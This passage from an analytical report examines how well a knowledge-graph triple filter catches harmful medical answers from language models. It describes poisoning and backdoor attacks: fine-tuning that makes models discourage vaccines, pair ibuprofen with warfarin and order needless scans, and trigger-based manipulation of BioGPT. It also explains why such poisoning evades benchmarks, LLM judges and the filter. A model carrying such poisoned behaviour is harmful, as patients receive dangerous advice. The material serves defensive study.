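Human review is probably the strongest check, and it may be practical for a small graph. At 30 seconds per triple, one person could review the New York team's 416,302 triples in about 3,500 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Reviewing SemMedDB at that rate would take over a million hours. After the first review, reviewers would only need to check new triples, and could start with those about treatments, contraindications and drug interactions.

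Language models could do some of the preparation. Manda describes DRAGON-AI, a system that drafts new entries for curators to approve. In tests on ten biomedical vocabularies, it was highly precise when proposing relations between broader and narrower concepts. Experts found most of its definitions acceptable but slightly worse than human ones, and specialists were better at noticing subtle mistakes. A hospital would therefore need reviewers who know the field. Even they could do little in 30 seconds beyond confirming that the paper makes the claim, and a well-written fabrication would pass that check.

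## Medical harms that a triple cannot express

The filter would miss some harmful answers even if its graph were complete and accurate. A triple has no place for a dose, a date or a patient's circumstances, and the filter can't look up a warning that an answer leaves out.

The table gives an example of each main kind of harm, assuming that the extraction step makes no mistakes and that the graph contains every true triple.

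| Kind of harm | Answer | Triple that passes the lookup | Why the answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Take methotrexate every day for your rheumatoid arthritis | Methotrexate, may treat, rheumatoid arthritis | Patients take it once a week for this disease, and daily doses can kill |
| Wrong for this patient | Tetracycline is the best treatment for your Lyme disease | Tetracycline, may treat, Lyme disease | The patient is 28 weeks pregnant, and the drug can harm the fetus |
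| Omitted warning | Acetaminophen will bring down your fever | Acetaminophen, may treat, fever | Many cold remedies also contain it, so the patient may take an overdose |
| Faulty reasoning | Enalapril is causing your cough, so stop taking it | Enalapril, may cause, cough | The cough began before the patient took the drug |
| Needless test | You need a CT scan to rule out a brain tumor | CT scan, may diagnose, brain tumor | The patient has ordinary tension headaches, and the scan exposes her to radiation |

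Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) give the tetracycline example in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* and note that amoxicillin is a safe and effective alternative in pregnancy. A check against the patient's conditions, like the one in CORE-Acu, could catch this error, but the New York filter has no such check.

The enalapril example is a real test case. Dry cough is one of the best-known side effects of enalapril, a blood-pressure drug. *Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures*, a trade-press article, reports that several models attributed the cough to the drug even though the prompt made clear that the cough came first, and some advised stopping the drug. HLTH (2026) adds that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the correct order but did not apply it. This is only one scenario, but in it the filter's fact lookup would confirm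 that enalapril can cause a cough, which might make a clinician more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### How many errors take these forms

No study seems to have measured what share of harmful medical answers a perfect triple check would miss. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) sorts medical hallucinations into seven categories, only one of which is false or outdated facts. The others include faulty reasoning, neglect of the context in the prompt, and unsafe recommendations, though the list doesn't show how common each category is.

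In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), a language model reviewed 213 prescriptions and raised 101 problems, 42 of which human judges classed as hallucinations. Nineteen of these were wrong advice about doses, 16 were drug interactions that the package inserts didn't mention, and seven were false indications. Claims about interactions and indications fit into triples, so a perfect lookup could catch 23 of the 42, or 55%. With only 42 errors, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

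The share would probably be lower for medical answers in general. The judges examined the problems the model raised, so an omitted warning couldn't appear among the 42.

When the researchers gave the model reference information about the drugs, hallucinations fell from 42 to 10. Eight of the remaining ten were interaction errors, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. A graph lookup might still be useful after this step, because a false interaction between two drugs is easy to write as a triple.

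### Errors of reasoning

Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. Physicians then audited the hallucinations that remained and attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If that is typical, adding facts to a graph would do little to fix the main source of error.

The physicians classified errors by their cause, but whether the filter can catch an error depends on the form it takes in the answer, so their results don't show that a fact lookup misses 64% to 72% of hallucinations. Kim and colleagues give, as one example of a reasoning error, the statement that lung infections are the main cause of congestive heart failure. A lookup could flag that statement because the faulty reasoning ends in a false general claim. But it would pass a wrong dose of methotrexate, even if the model gave that dose because it didn't know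 the right one.

*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of this research, advises caution about the figure because it comes from one study and one evaluation dataset. Caution is also warranted because physicians often disagree about what kind of mistake a model has made. In an earlier version of the study, seven annotators with medical training reviewed answers about 20 published hospital cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two annotators' labels was only 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the level of risk.

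In one of those cases, GPT-4o wrote a timeline of a patient's illness, and three annotators each objected to something different. One said it left out stomach surgery six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another said it didn't account for the dates of two visits to the doctor, and the third said it put some examination findings at the wrong time. None of these objections concerns a general medical fact that the filter could look up.

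The models in this study were not deliberately poisoned, and an attack could change the mix of errors. An attacker who plants "metoprolol treats asthma" adds an error that a triple can express. A lookup may therefore work better on a poisoned model than on an ordinary one, as long as the attacker chooses a simple factual falsehood.

### An attack on recommendations

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, chose recommendations instead. They summarised 1,200 hospital discharge notes with GPT-4, used 1,000 of the summaries for training and kept 200 for testing. For each patient, a model wrote one normal answer and one harmful answer to each of three questions:

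- Should this patient have the covid-19 vaccine? The harmful answer argued against it.
- What are the diagnosis and the drug treatment? The harmful answer always added ibuprofen and warfarin, which together can cause serious bleeding.
- Which tests does this patient need? The harmful answer added ultrasound, X-ray, MRI and CT scans.

The team then fine-tuned several models on either the normal answers or the harmful ones. As in Han and colleagues' weight-editing attack, the attacker has to get other people to use the altered model. The share of poisoned training data was much larger than in the New York experiment. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the training examples were poisoned.

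The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation for the test patients.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean training | GPT-4o, poisoned training | Llama 3.3 70B, clean training | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
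| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Yang and colleagues didn't test a graph filter on these answers, but the prompts used to produce them give a fair idea of what it would do.

A triple check might catch the vaccine advice, depending on the wording. Suppose the patient has heart failure. If the answer says the vaccine is contraindicated in heart failure, the program doesn't find that triple in the graph and flags the answer. If the answer says the vaccine is "not recommended", the negation rule applies. The program looks up the closest relation, perhaps "may treat" or "contraindication", but a correct graph has neither between this vaccine and heart failure. The lookup fails, the program reverses the result, and the false advice passes. An answer could also support its conclusion with a real but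 rare side effect, which would pass too.

The filter would probably miss many dangerous drug combinations. Suppose an answer recommends ibuprofen and warfarin to a patient with a fever and an irregular heartbeat. The triples "ibuprofen, may treat, fever" and "warfarin, may treat, atrial fibrillation" are both true, but taking the two drugs together is dangerous. The graph may well record this interaction, but the filter wouldn't look it up because the answer makes no claim about it. A program that checked every pair of recommended drugs against a list of interactions would easily catch it. If the patient had neither condition, the New York filter might flag the answer, provided that GPT-4 extracted a claim that ibuprofen treats whatever the patient does have.

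Unnecessary tests are the hardest to catch. An MRI scan can help diagnose a stroke, and no triple records whether a particular patient needs one. Even a doctor might see nothing odd in a single answer, since the cleanly trained GPT-4o recommended a CT scan for three quarters of the patients. The change is much clearer across many patients, where MRI recommendations rose from 45.5% to 97.0%.

A hospital could therefore look for this attack by counting recommendations instead of checking claims. It would need earlier counts from the same model, because recommendation rates differ between models even without poisoning. Before fine-tuning, the models in the study recommended the vaccine for 8% to 100% of patients, depending on the model.

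Some of the harmful answers were wrong only for the particular patient. Yang and colleagues found recommendations of ibuprofen for people with kidney disease, and of MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The poisoning was hard to detect with the usual benchmarks. GPT-4o's scores after clean and poisoned training differed by less than four percentage points in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was a drop from 67.7% to 61.2% on PubMedQA after the drug attack, which is too large to attribute confidently to chance. But a tester who saw only the 61.2% would have no reason to suspect poisoning, since the model trained on clean answers about medical tests scored 61.6%.

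Asking another language model to spot the harmful answers didn't work either. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 distinguished clean from malicious responses with an accuracy below 1%. Guessing would be right about half the time if the two kinds were equally common, so this figure probably means that GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the malicious responses.

### Hidden triggers and outputs that make no claim

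The fine-tuned models in that study gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, without a secret phrase in the prompt. If a model has a backdoor that such a phrase triggers, the filter can't detect the phrase, because it reads only the answer. A hospital that tests the model and the filter on ordinary questions will then see only normal answers.

Once the trigger appears, the filter can catch the model's answer if it contains a false factual claim. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) manipulated BioGPT, a biomedical language model, with examples such as recommending mesna instead of Tylenol (acetaminophen) for pain. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and isn't a painkiller, so "mesna, may treat, pain" should fail the lookup. Das and colleagues call mesna a "trigger word", but in this example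 it is the word the attacker wants in the answer. The lookup would work just as well if a secret phrase in the prompt produced the same answer.

A reviewer could still miss the correct flag among the filter's many false alarms and, even after noticing it, would have little reason to connect it with an attack.

A trigger can also make a model produce output that contains no factual claim, such as the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A clinical assistant might refuse to answer, leave out a warning or reveal a patient's details. If it can use hospital software, it might order a scan or send a record to someone outside the hospital. The filter was built to check medical statements, so preventing these harms would require other controls, such as limits on which actions the assistant can take.

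Rewording the prompt before the model reads it might remove some triggers. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts, the success rate of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o fell by an average of 42.7%. This suggests that the harmful behaviour depended partly on the exact wording of the training questions, and that those questions acted a little like triggers. But if the attacker also trained the model on paraphrased prompts, rewording lowered the success rate by only 10.5%, and didn't lower it at all for Llama 3.3.

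### Adding context to a claim

An obvious fix is to let a claim have more than three parts. "Ibuprofen, may treat, pain" could include the condition "if the patient doesn't take warfarin", and a methotrexate triple could include "once a week". The filter would then compare the conditions as well as the concepts.

Elliott, Levitt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overdose?*, tested quadruples, which are triples with a fourth field for context. They used GPT-4 to split 44 PubMed abstracts into short statements, replace words such as "it" with the things they referred to, extract triples, and add the context field to each. To see how much meaning survived, they had a language model turn each record back into a sentence, then measured the similarity between that sentence's embedding and the original's. An identical sentence would score 1.

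| Records extracted from the sentence | Share of the data | Median similarity with context | Median similarity without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 0.933 | 0.921 |
| Two | 37% | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Three or more | 20% | 0.804 | 0.879 |
| All | 100% | 0.908 | 0.905 |

Context made almost no difference overall, but it clearly worsened the result for sentences that yielded three or more records. Most of these sentences contained lists, such as several risk factors for one disease. Elliott and colleagues attribute the lists to the order of their processing steps and argue that these cases shouldn't count against the method. But these cases matter a great deal for checking medical advice, because prescriptions and recommended tests often come as lists.

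The experiment measured how well a record preserved a sentence, not whether the record helped to detect a false one. Embedding similarity is a poor guide to detection, because sentences such as "take methotrexate once a week" and "take methotrexate once a day" differ by one word and may have very close embeddings. The context field also held the reason for extracting a relation, which may not include the conditions under which the relation is true.

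Extraction takes more computation when it includes context. Elliott and colleagues describe their method as resource-intensive, and it uses a language model for several steps, compared with one in the New York filter. Each additional part also adds another chance of a mismatch. If, for illustration, a program matches each part correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it matches a whole triple correctly 73% of the time and a whole four-part record 66% of the time.

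Conditions are also harder to match than names. The program has to compare numbers to apply a rule about children under 16 to a 12-year-old. It needs the week when the third trimester starts in order to apply a third-trimester rule to a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant. Hand-written rules can handle common cases. For free text, the filter would probably need a language model to check whether two conditions match, and it would then lose some of the independence that a graph lookup offers.

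Somebody would also have to add the conditions to the graph. Reviewing the triples in the New York graph would already take one person about two years, so checking ten conditions for each triple could take about 20 years. Under the closed-world rule, every missing condition could cause another false alarm.

Doses are probably the best place to start, because a program can compare a number with a limit exactly. PharmGraph-Auditor already keeps its dose limits in tables for this purpose. Omitted warnings need a different kind of check, because an answer that leaves one out contains no claim that the program could attach a condition to. The program would need a list of the warnings required for each recommendation. As with a list of prohibitions, it would also have to distinguish recommending a drug from merely mentioning it.
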